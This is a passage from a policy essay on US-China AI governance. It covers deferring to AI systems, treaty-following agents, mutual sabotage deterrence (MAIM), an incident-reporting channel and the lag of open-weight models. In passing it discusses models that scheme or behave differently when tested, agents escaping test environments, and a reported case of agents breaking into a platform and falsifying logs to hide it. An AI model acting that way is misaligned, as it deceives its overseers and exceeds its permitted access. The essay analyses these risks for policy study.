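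Faster change makes all this harder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties:

- **Power shift.** A promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Suppose a government agrees to forfeit a trillion dollars if it breaks its word. That is a serious penalty now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made a hundred times larger.
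- **Type shift.** The government itself may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious once domination looks possible.

An enforcer that later leaders could not switch off would help with both, but only once it had enough force to restrain the stronger side.

*freeing thucydides* accepts that rapid change worsens commitment problems, but argues that higher stakes also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. If one country approached a decisive advantage, the others would bargain or threaten while they still could. One reader replied that the uncertainty might become intolerable and lead to war instead, and asked why AI should improve coordination faster than it raises the risk of one side taking everything. The author has no firm answer, and admits that building the deals, verifying them and learning to trust the AIs could all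 be slow, and that one actor may win first.

### Handing over to the weakest system that can do the job

If a handover has to come early, the choice of system matters a lot. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, February 2026) discusses this choice inside an AI company. Greenblatt and Stastny use "defer" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safer successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. They recommend deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for that work, and probably no more capable than top human experts.

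The essay's main reason for handing over early is that less capable systems are less likely to scheme. Their work is also easier to check, which makes it easier to train them to pursue what people want on tasks where nobody can check the answer. A weaker system would find it harder to seize power and would do less damage if stolen. The essay warns that companies may instead delay a handover because it sounds frightening, while continuing to build more powerful models.

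A smarter system would work faster, but Redwood Research thinks this would save little time overall. A system working at 20 times human speed would do a year of human research in about 18 days, and a smarter one working at 500 times human speed would do it in less than a day. But people would need at least a few months to make either handover safe, so the difference would be a small part of the total. The first system could also spend some of its time working out whether it was wise to build the smarter one.

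The first system does not have to be perfect, only aligned and sensible enough to improve the alignment and judgement of its successors, which can improve their own successors in turn. The essay's guess is that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers, but it expresses uncertainty about how easy a good start would be. It says that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be far better.

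The argument has two weak points even inside a company. It assumes someone has already dealt with scheming, tampered training data, and models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. The minimum capability may also be dangerously high. If the job requires an AI that learns as efficiently as the best human experts, that AI might soon become far more capable than any of them, because it can train on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime.

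Part of the argument carries over to a verifier between states. A verifier that only looks for illegal training runs has a narrower job than an AI that manages a company's whole safety strategy. Inspectors could test it by hiding a cluster of chips and checking whether it finds them. Both governments would find a weaker model easier to examine. Redwood Research also allows for deferring to AI on some tasks while people keep control of others, which would suit a verifier that starts by sorting data for human inspectors.

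Other parts do not carry over. The essay proposes that a chosen group of people, such as part of the American government, remain able to correct the AI. China would be very unlikely to accept a judge that the American government could correct. If every correction needed both governments' approval, a cheating government could block the one that would expose it. The company's AI may also have to stay ahead of foreign rivals or even sabotage them to gain time, which would disqualify it as a neutral judge.

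The essay sets aside deliberate tampering, which would be a central worry between rival states. How capable a verifier must be also depends on how well the other side can cheat. If a state used a more advanced AI to forge its records, a verifier of human ability might miss the forgery. The parties would have to keep upgrading the verifier and would gradually lose the safety of using a weak system. A treaty that capped everyone's AI would reduce this problem, but only if it were already in force.

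### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could start more modestly, without sharing a judge, by deploying the agents that *Treaty-Following AI* proposes, which refuse orders that would breach a treaty. Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and a general tells an agent to shut down a rival's grid. The agent would look up the relevant provision, consider its plausible readings and check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. If the chance of a breach was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse.

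As governments hand more of their work to AI, those that mean to keep a treaty will find it harder to prove this. The proposal responds to that problem. A human officer might refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or fear a trial years later. An AI agent loyal only to its government would have little reason to do any of these things. It might even break the treaty without an order if it calculated that its government would benefit. Rivals could not tell whether anybody had ordered the breach, and might assume that the government had. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

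The proposal needs no central enforcer, and mistakes would do less harm than they would with an armed one. If an agent wrongly refuses a lawful request, officials can appeal to the tribunal or give the job to a person. The tribunal could put hypothetical cases to the agents in advance and build up a set of rulings for them to follow. Rival governments could also study those rulings before they trusted an AI to judge anyone else.

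The proposal describes the agents of its time as too brittle for this role. In the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary international case, AI-written submissions earned average to superior scores. Judges praised their organisation but found their legal analysis weak. In other experiments, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, but further questioning showed that they had not used that method to reach their answers. Better models may fix much of this, but it is harder to rule out that a model follows the treaty only when it recognises a test.

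An agent skilled at legal reasoning might argue that a treaty does not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state. The parties could close that loophole by naming the agents that the treaty covers. But if fifty agents divide up an operation, each may find its own step lawful even though the whole operation breaks the treaty.

The greater difficulty is checking the other side's agents. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing their weights with those of an approved version, or requiring them to connect regularly to a certified server that would audit a sample of their legal judgements. Neither method would expose agents run in a secret data centre or by a private company on a government's behalf. Developers also replace models often, so the parties would have to repeat the checks for each new version. They could instead let current agents ensure that their successors comply,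 but that would give those agents extensive access to government systems, which a misaligned agent could abuse.

A state that gained a decisive advantage could also replace its treaty-following agents with ones that obey the state. The proposal would make casual or deniable breaches less likely, but it would not protect a weak state from a much stronger one that had decided to leave the treaty.

### Bargains that need an uncertain winner

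Some deals become impossible if the parties wait too long. A homeowner cannot buy insurance against lightning after it has struck the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with one. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

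How attractive this is depends on how much they dislike risk. Forethought assumes that each country values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth the same as a certain 100 units, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. The deal offers fifty times as much. On the same assumption, a country with probability p of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 10,000 raised to the power p, which gives these minimum shares:

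| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side should accept | Least the weaker side should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | about 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | about 879 |

The gains from a deal shrink as the winner becomes clearer, and disappear when the outcome is certain. The stronger side will no longer accept an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. If states are this cautious, they have more time to reach a deal, which weakens the argument for haste. They could still agree to equal shares when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. But if they cared only about the average outcome, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, and their only reason to share would be to avoid the losses from fighting. Leaders who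 are confident of winning, or who value total victory for its own sake, may be closer to this second case.

Uncertainty also reduces how much reassurance rivals need to refrain from attacking. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up later. A modest promise might be enough while these doubts last, but even an elaborate one may fail once rivals are certain that America will dominate.

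The parties would still have to enforce their agreement. Forethought suggests that they could grow at matching rates and punish small violations, as long as each can see what the other is doing, no single move is decisive, and both care enough about the future. They could also put AI systems in charge of retaliation, with orders to retaliate even when doing so was no longer useful. This would resemble the Cold War "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear retaliation, but the responses would be proportionate to the offence. Most ambitiously, they could jointly create a military force controlled by an AI bound to the terms of the deal.

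In the past, any world police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought hopes that an AI-controlled force could avoid this because its motives could, in principle, be tamper-proof and easy to verify. *freeing thucydides* is much less optimistic, granting that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave. If verifying an AI's motives remains difficult, the best enforcement method will not be ready when the bargain is most valuable. Forethought acknowledges that the methods would be relatively untested and might seem too strange to the people in charge. It is unsure whether such a deal could work, but is more hopeful than not.

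Even a deal that worked might be a bad one. Its terms would reflect who held power at signing, and any mistakes in them could last indefinitely. In Forethought's example, two governments divide future resources between themselves, and the rest of the world has no say. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make this permanent.

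Temporary terms would limit the damage. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove to be. But a side that had pulled ahead by the time of the review could demand better terms. Both sides would know this from the start, so they might spend the years before the review racing for the stronger bargaining position, and the deal could collapse before the review began.

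## The case for deterrence as a bridge

Deterrence only requires each government to believe that its rival would wreck any attempt to pull decisively ahead. Plan A, by contrast, requires a treaty, and an early handover requires a settlement that both governments would trust an AI to enforce. If deterrence held for some years, inspectors and engineers could use the time to find out whether an AI verifier deserves trust.

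### Sabotage in place of a treaty

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

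An American recursion could end badly for China in two ways. The United States might control the result and dictate terms to everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger everyone, including China. Either risk would give China a reason to stop the project, however friendly American intentions were, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. This is close to Powell's account of preventive war, except that the state that fears decline attacks only the project that would shift the balance of power.

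Hendrycks and colleagues think a capable state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide or defend. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They conclude that this kind of deterrence already exists and that states only need to recognise it.

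The proposed ladder of responses starts with espionage. The second rung is covert sabotage, which slows a project while leaving its owners unsure of the cause. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical strikes on the same sites and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that suffers the milder attacks can still back down before the worse ones. Both sides need to know the ladder in advance so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

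The paper recommends several measures to keep the standoff from escalating. Governments would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would prepare cyberattacks to make missile strikes less likely. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres. This agreement would be modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. One day, AI inspectors might read a site's code and commands and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, as an AI verifier would on the second step of the ladder of authority.

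Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope AI will make the rivals richer and ease the tension between them, and that the rivals will then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with agreed shares of the benefits.

### Whether there is time to act

Deterrence by sabotage works only if the watching state can detect a dangerous project, decide what to do and act before the rival gains an irreversible lead. The time available runs from the start of the forbidden work, so each month that the work goes undetected leaves one month less to decide and act. A lead becomes irreversible when sabotage can no longer undo it, for example because the rival has copied its best system to places that no attacker can find.

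Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival begins a recursion that would give it an irreversible lead in twelve months. The watching state needs four months to detect the project, two to decide and three to carry out enough sabotage to stop it. That takes nine months and leaves three to spare. Faster AI progress would shorten the rival's twelve months but would not by itself shorten the watching state's nine.

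| Speed of the rival's progress | Time to an irreversible lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 12 months | Sabotage succeeds with 3 months to spare |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | Sabotage comes 1 month too late |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | The rival wins as the other side reaches its decision |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 months | The rival wins almost 3 months before anyone detects the project |

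The margin disappears if progress is a third faster than expected. Twelve months is close to Lifland's estimate for a full-speed race, so the example is not especially pessimistic.

AI would also help the watching state by searching satellite images and intercepted messages faster than human analysts, which would shorten detection. The decision is harder to speed up, because a president has to judge whether incomplete evidence justifies attacking a nuclear power. A government could save those two months by letting a machine order the attack, but that would hand the decision to a system that nobody yet had good reason to trust. Faster progress would therefore push states towards the early handover that deterrence is supposed to postpone.

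Nobody knows how long a recursion would take. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that most projections put it at months to years, which they think gives rivals plenty of time. But at the short end of that range, the watching state in the example would fail. They add that states could move the forbidden threshold to an earlier stage if a recursion turned out to be too fast. That would help if states could detect the earlier stage.

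### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies would watch computing power, chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much, and neither shows up in a satellite photograph. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

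Overestimating a rival's AI progress is dangerous, and so is underestimating it. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and Washington sabotages a harmless project. In another, American spies miss a new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. Rivals would also have a lot to monitor, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites. A government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

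Such uncertainty can cause an attack even when both sides would prefer to wait. If Washington thinks Beijing is about to strike American data centres, it may want to strike first, and Beijing can reason the same way. Private information is thus again a cause of war, and here each side has more reason than usual to hide what it has.

Even a well-informed government would need to know which signs to look for. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If the United States automated its research a little more each month, China might never find a month that clearly justified an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute, adds that a better programming model is also a step towards automated research, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers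 cannot reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know less than they do. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja think a huge fleet of AI systems doing research on its own would be a clear enough case, and that governments could refine the threshold through regular talks.

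These examples are more reassuring about sudden acts than about gradual ones. If a cyberattack blacks out a country, everyone knows it has happened. If a laboratory's AI systems go from doing half of its research to doing most of it, even the laboratory's managers may disagree about when people stopped being in charge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, in the worst case, the rival would learn it had crossed a line only from the first act of sabotage. The rival might well see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

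### Delay and its limits

Even if the watching state finds the right project in time, MIRI's essay doubts that sabotage would stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes tabletop exercises its author watched, in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Development slowed but never stopped, though the essay acknowledges that the sample was small.

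The example in months shows why delay matters. The sabotage ends in the ninth month, when the rival is three months from an irreversible lead. If it sets the rival back by five months, the rival then needs eight months to reach that lead. A second round of detection, decision and action would finish a month too late if it took nine months, as the first did. The watching state might decide faster the second time, since it had already decided on sabotage once, but the rival would also try harder to hide.

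Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its programme and hope to avoid the sabotage, because halting would also mean losing the programme.

Suppose that state values winning the race at V, sabotage has a probability p of stopping the attempt, and a failed attempt brings an extra loss c, such as wasted money, damaged equipment or a wider conflict. Compared with giving up, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pc on average, so a state that cares about the average outcome holds back only if p is greater than V/(V + c). Sabotage must therefore succeed more than 90 per cent of the time if winning is worth nine times the loss from failing, and more than 50 per cent of the time if the two are equal.

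A government whose sabotage is unreliable can therefore deter a rival only by making failure more painful. MIRI's essay describes this as a move from denial, which makes an attempt fail, to punishment, which harms the rival even if the attempt succeeds. Punishment means hitting other data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which carries a higher risk of war. The essay also notes, in MAIM's favour, that cautious leaders may give up a project that has a high chance of failing even when the average outcome favours trying.

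Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threats would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. It might also choose safer methods if the riskiest ones were the most likely to provoke an attack. This is a good answer for a temporary arrangement, which only needs to gain enough time to build trust in a verifier. But using sabotage to gain that time would also damage the relationship in which the two sides have to build trust.

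### The danger of provoking war

The United States might be able to deter China from sabotaging American AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders took this seriously, they might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the immediate danger of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja offer this vague threat as proof that deterrence can work without clear lines, but it also gives China a reason not to carry out its part of MAIM.

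Both governments would have to be very sure that a lead in AI meant domination, and Wildeford and Delaney give reasons why it might not. Progress could be smooth enough that no country gets far ahead, and they estimated that China was only about six months behind at the time of writing. China might also steal the best American models. Nuclear forces could survive an AI-guided attack, so even a much weaker state could retaliate. Governments also currently treat training an AI model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM would require those attitudes to change.

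Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Under MAIM, a state therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and it matters little whether the victim can prove who sabotaged its project. They also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. In their view, a bid for total domination is the real act of aggression.

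MAIM's proponents are right that the race would be dangerous even without MAIM. But their claim that MAIM makes it less dangerous depends on measures such as agreed escalation ladders and inspections, which the United States and China have not adopted. Without those measures, MAIM is little more than a prediction that frightened states will attack each other's laboratories.

History only partly supports the forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a closer parallel, in which the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China, then far weaker than it is now, tested a bomb in 1964.

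The leading state may also refuse to remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States fortifies its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and agreed escalation ladders. This strategy would preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which some American leaders would not want to give up.

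### Earlier warning and exposed data centres

If the final stage of AI development is too fast and too hard to see, states could draw the line much earlier. MIRI's essay suggests drawing it at the making of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both come before training and are far easier to observe. If a rival in the example needed eighteen months to build a data centre before starting its twelve-month project, the watching state would have thirty months to act. But a line there would stop a lot of harmless AI as well as dangerous AI. It would come close to the halt in MIRI's draft treaty, except that states would impose it on each other through sabotage instead of agreeing to it.

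Plan A would shorten the time needed for action by putting each side's new data centres within the other's reach. A government that can switch off or destroy a site within hours doesn't need three months of sabotage, and its rival knows this from the start. In the example, cutting the time for action from three months to almost nothing would reduce the total from nine months to six, and the arrangement would still hold if AI progress ran at nearly twice the expected speed.

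Exposed data centres might also tempt a government to strike first, since destroying the other side's would leave it with the only ones. The threat of retaliation should restrain it. Missiles don't depend on data centres, so the victim could still destroy the attacker's the next day, leaving neither side with any. This would change if AI gave one side a reliable defence against missiles, so the arrangement has to include limits on such defences. The arrangement also doesn't address hidden sites, and a government with half a million chips in a secret location might welcome the destruction of everyone else's.

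States could go further and share the computers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together. They also note that policymakers have shown little interest in an international AI consortium in the spirit of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. A shared facility with joint off-switches would create what might be called multi-sovereign deterrence. Several governments would depend on the same site, and any of them could threaten to shut it down if another tried to take it over or use it for a forbidden project.

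The members would have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the facility. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance in any year of wanting to stop it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. If any one member can stop it, the facility has a 59 per cent chance of running all year without interruption. If two must agree, the chance rises to 92 per cent, but a state with the other four allied against it could no longer stop the facility to protect itself. China and the United States would probably each insist on the power to stop it alone.

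The host country's soldiers could also seize the building. To guard against this, the other members could keep some of the digital keys abroad, or put the site where they could destroy it, as in Plan A. The facility would have a large advantage for building trust, because every member would see the same records. Members could try an AI verifier there on real work and compare its findings with those of their own inspectors. They would still need another way to find out whether a member was running a secret project at home.

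### The warning channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments can also reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by telling each other when something has gone wrong. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts they published. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text refers to AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

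Neither leader presented this as a step towards limits on AI. Before the summit Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control.

The channel raises practical questions that a future verifier would face too. Paul Triolo, who analyzes Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental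 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

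Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites China's state news agency. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government had objected. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic safeguards, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a session separate from the presidents' talks.

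Even a modest communication channel would be useful alongside MAIM. Covert sabotage is hard to trace, so if an American AI agent escaped its test environment and damaged a Chinese data centre, the damage could look like a deliberate attack. A prompt call to explain the accident might prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked deliberately could make the same call, so the other side would want evidence. Company records might not be enough. VOA reports that when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

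The channel would not help against a deliberate bid for dominance, because no government would use it to report its own secret project. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

### Models that anyone can download

The threat of sabotage works against someone who can be found, has a lot to lose and hasn't finished their project. A government building a giant data centre meets all three conditions, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model meets none of them. Somebody else has already done the expensive training, and destroying one of thousands of identical copies would barely affect the rest.

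The number of actors alone makes a large difference to whether deterrence works. Suppose a threat deters 99 per cent of those who would otherwise do something catastrophic. If five governments are tempted, there is a 95 per cent chance that all of them hold back. If ten thousand individuals are tempted, about a hundred will act anyway. Some of those individuals may also want the chaos that is meant to deter them.

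Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and address terrorists and small hostile states through a separate pillar, nonproliferation, which aims to limit what they can do rather than change their minds. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences for every sale and chips that can report their location. Companies would protect model weights from theft by terrorists and by their own employees, build safeguards into the AI services they sell, and check who their customers are before giving them access to dangerous knowledge. Most relevant here, governments would agree to ban the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

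These measures work mainly before a model spreads. Tracking chips can stop a terrorist group from training a large model but is much less effective at stopping it from running a small one. Safeguards on a company's service don't restrict people who have their own copy of the model.

Governments could try to extend deterrence to the release of models by threatening any state that let its companies publish a dangerous one. The threat would have to prevent every such release, because a company can post a model's weights in a day and sabotage achieves nothing after that. Both governments would also need to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a very small first step towards that agreement.

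MAIM's two aims also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could keep their secrets from the best foreign intelligence services, and they do not ask companies to try. Deterrence even benefits when rivals can see into each other's laboratories. But once Chinese spies steal a model from an American company, there are copies on both American and Chinese computers, and a criminal or a careless official could take it from either. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that the gap between rivals provokes sabotage, and that theft can narrow this gap. Publishing the model would narrow it even more, but would also give the same capability to everyone whom the nonproliferation pillar is supposed to exclude.

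Deterrence between governments also weakens as AI becomes cheaper to develop, because it relies on dangerous projects needing sites large enough to find and attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspection to help in the far future, when development may need fewer computers, spread more widely. Arnold objects that these inspection tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

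### Whether threats would produce a verifier

Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a natural route to verification. States will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their data centres without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would provide one. The owner of a data centre that only runs a shopping service would want to prove that before somebody attacked it.

Verification would in turn make deterrence more stable. If continuous inspection cut detection time in the example from four months to one, the total would fall from nine months to six. The threat would then remain credible as long as AI progressed at less than twice the expected speed, and better evidence would lead to fewer attacks on harmless sites. Even an AI system on the first or second step of the ladder, which sorts data or issues findings but has no power to punish anyone, would help.

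MIRI's essay objects that the argument is circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous. It could threaten a rival's other property until the rival allowed inspections, but that would be blackmail on a scale the essay considers unprecedented. The argument is less circular than this suggests, since satellites and spies can already find the largest data centres, and a state could ask for access to those first. The problem would remain for smaller and better-hidden sites.

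A government also has reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspection shows a rival where to strike. A state will accept that risk only if it believes that passing an inspection will protect it, and that protection depends on a promise the rival could break once it knows where to strike. A state that expects to be sabotaged whatever it discloses is better off hiding. A state that can reliably sabotage its rivals may also see little need for a treaty, and may fear that signing one would mean giving up that ability.

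Sabotage methods also pose a particular problem for an AI verifier. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to expand their ability to interfere secretly with a rival's AI development. A state could use the same skills to corrupt a verifier it was training jointly with its rival, and each year of practice would give the rival more reason to suspect that it had. The two governments could agree to exempt the verifier and its training data from sabotage, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

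## How fast dangerous capabilities spread, and the case for adapting instead

Slowing down, handing over early and deterring rivals all work best while only a few organisations have the dangerous systems. People who favour adaptation expect dangerous capabilities to spread widely within months or a few years, whatever governments agree, so they think governments should use that time to make the capabilities less harmful. Their case depends on how fast capabilities spread and whether defenders can prepare in time.

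### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and measured the time back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better, then averaged these gaps.

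This is a generous definition of catching up. The scores are uncertain, so the analysts recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the analysts had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Two other facts suggest the true gap is wider: open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show.

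The lag has also varied a lot. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it had averaged three months since January 2023. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, using a different test, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open model that reasoned at length before answering, came only four months after its closed counterpart.

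In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured only hacking ability, in two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro roughly matched one released five months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. In most of its 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months.

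The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to one released six months earlier, and similar on hacking to one released four months earlier. CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, but CAISI (2026) noted that some of its tests were not public. The same model can therefore look two, five or eight months behind, depending on who tests it and which tests they use.

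The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. On 16 October 2026, the group reported that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

| Open-weight model and type of test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best available each day, broad index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | May 2026 | 8 months |
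| GLM-5.2, all areas | July 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of four to eight months fits all of this, but it may not hold for the most dangerous skills. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Three months later UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Given 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 also completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

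These figures also assume that the frontier keeps advancing. If governments froze it but did not restrict open release, open models, which trail by four to eight months, would probably catch up in roughly that time.

### Five routes out of the laboratory

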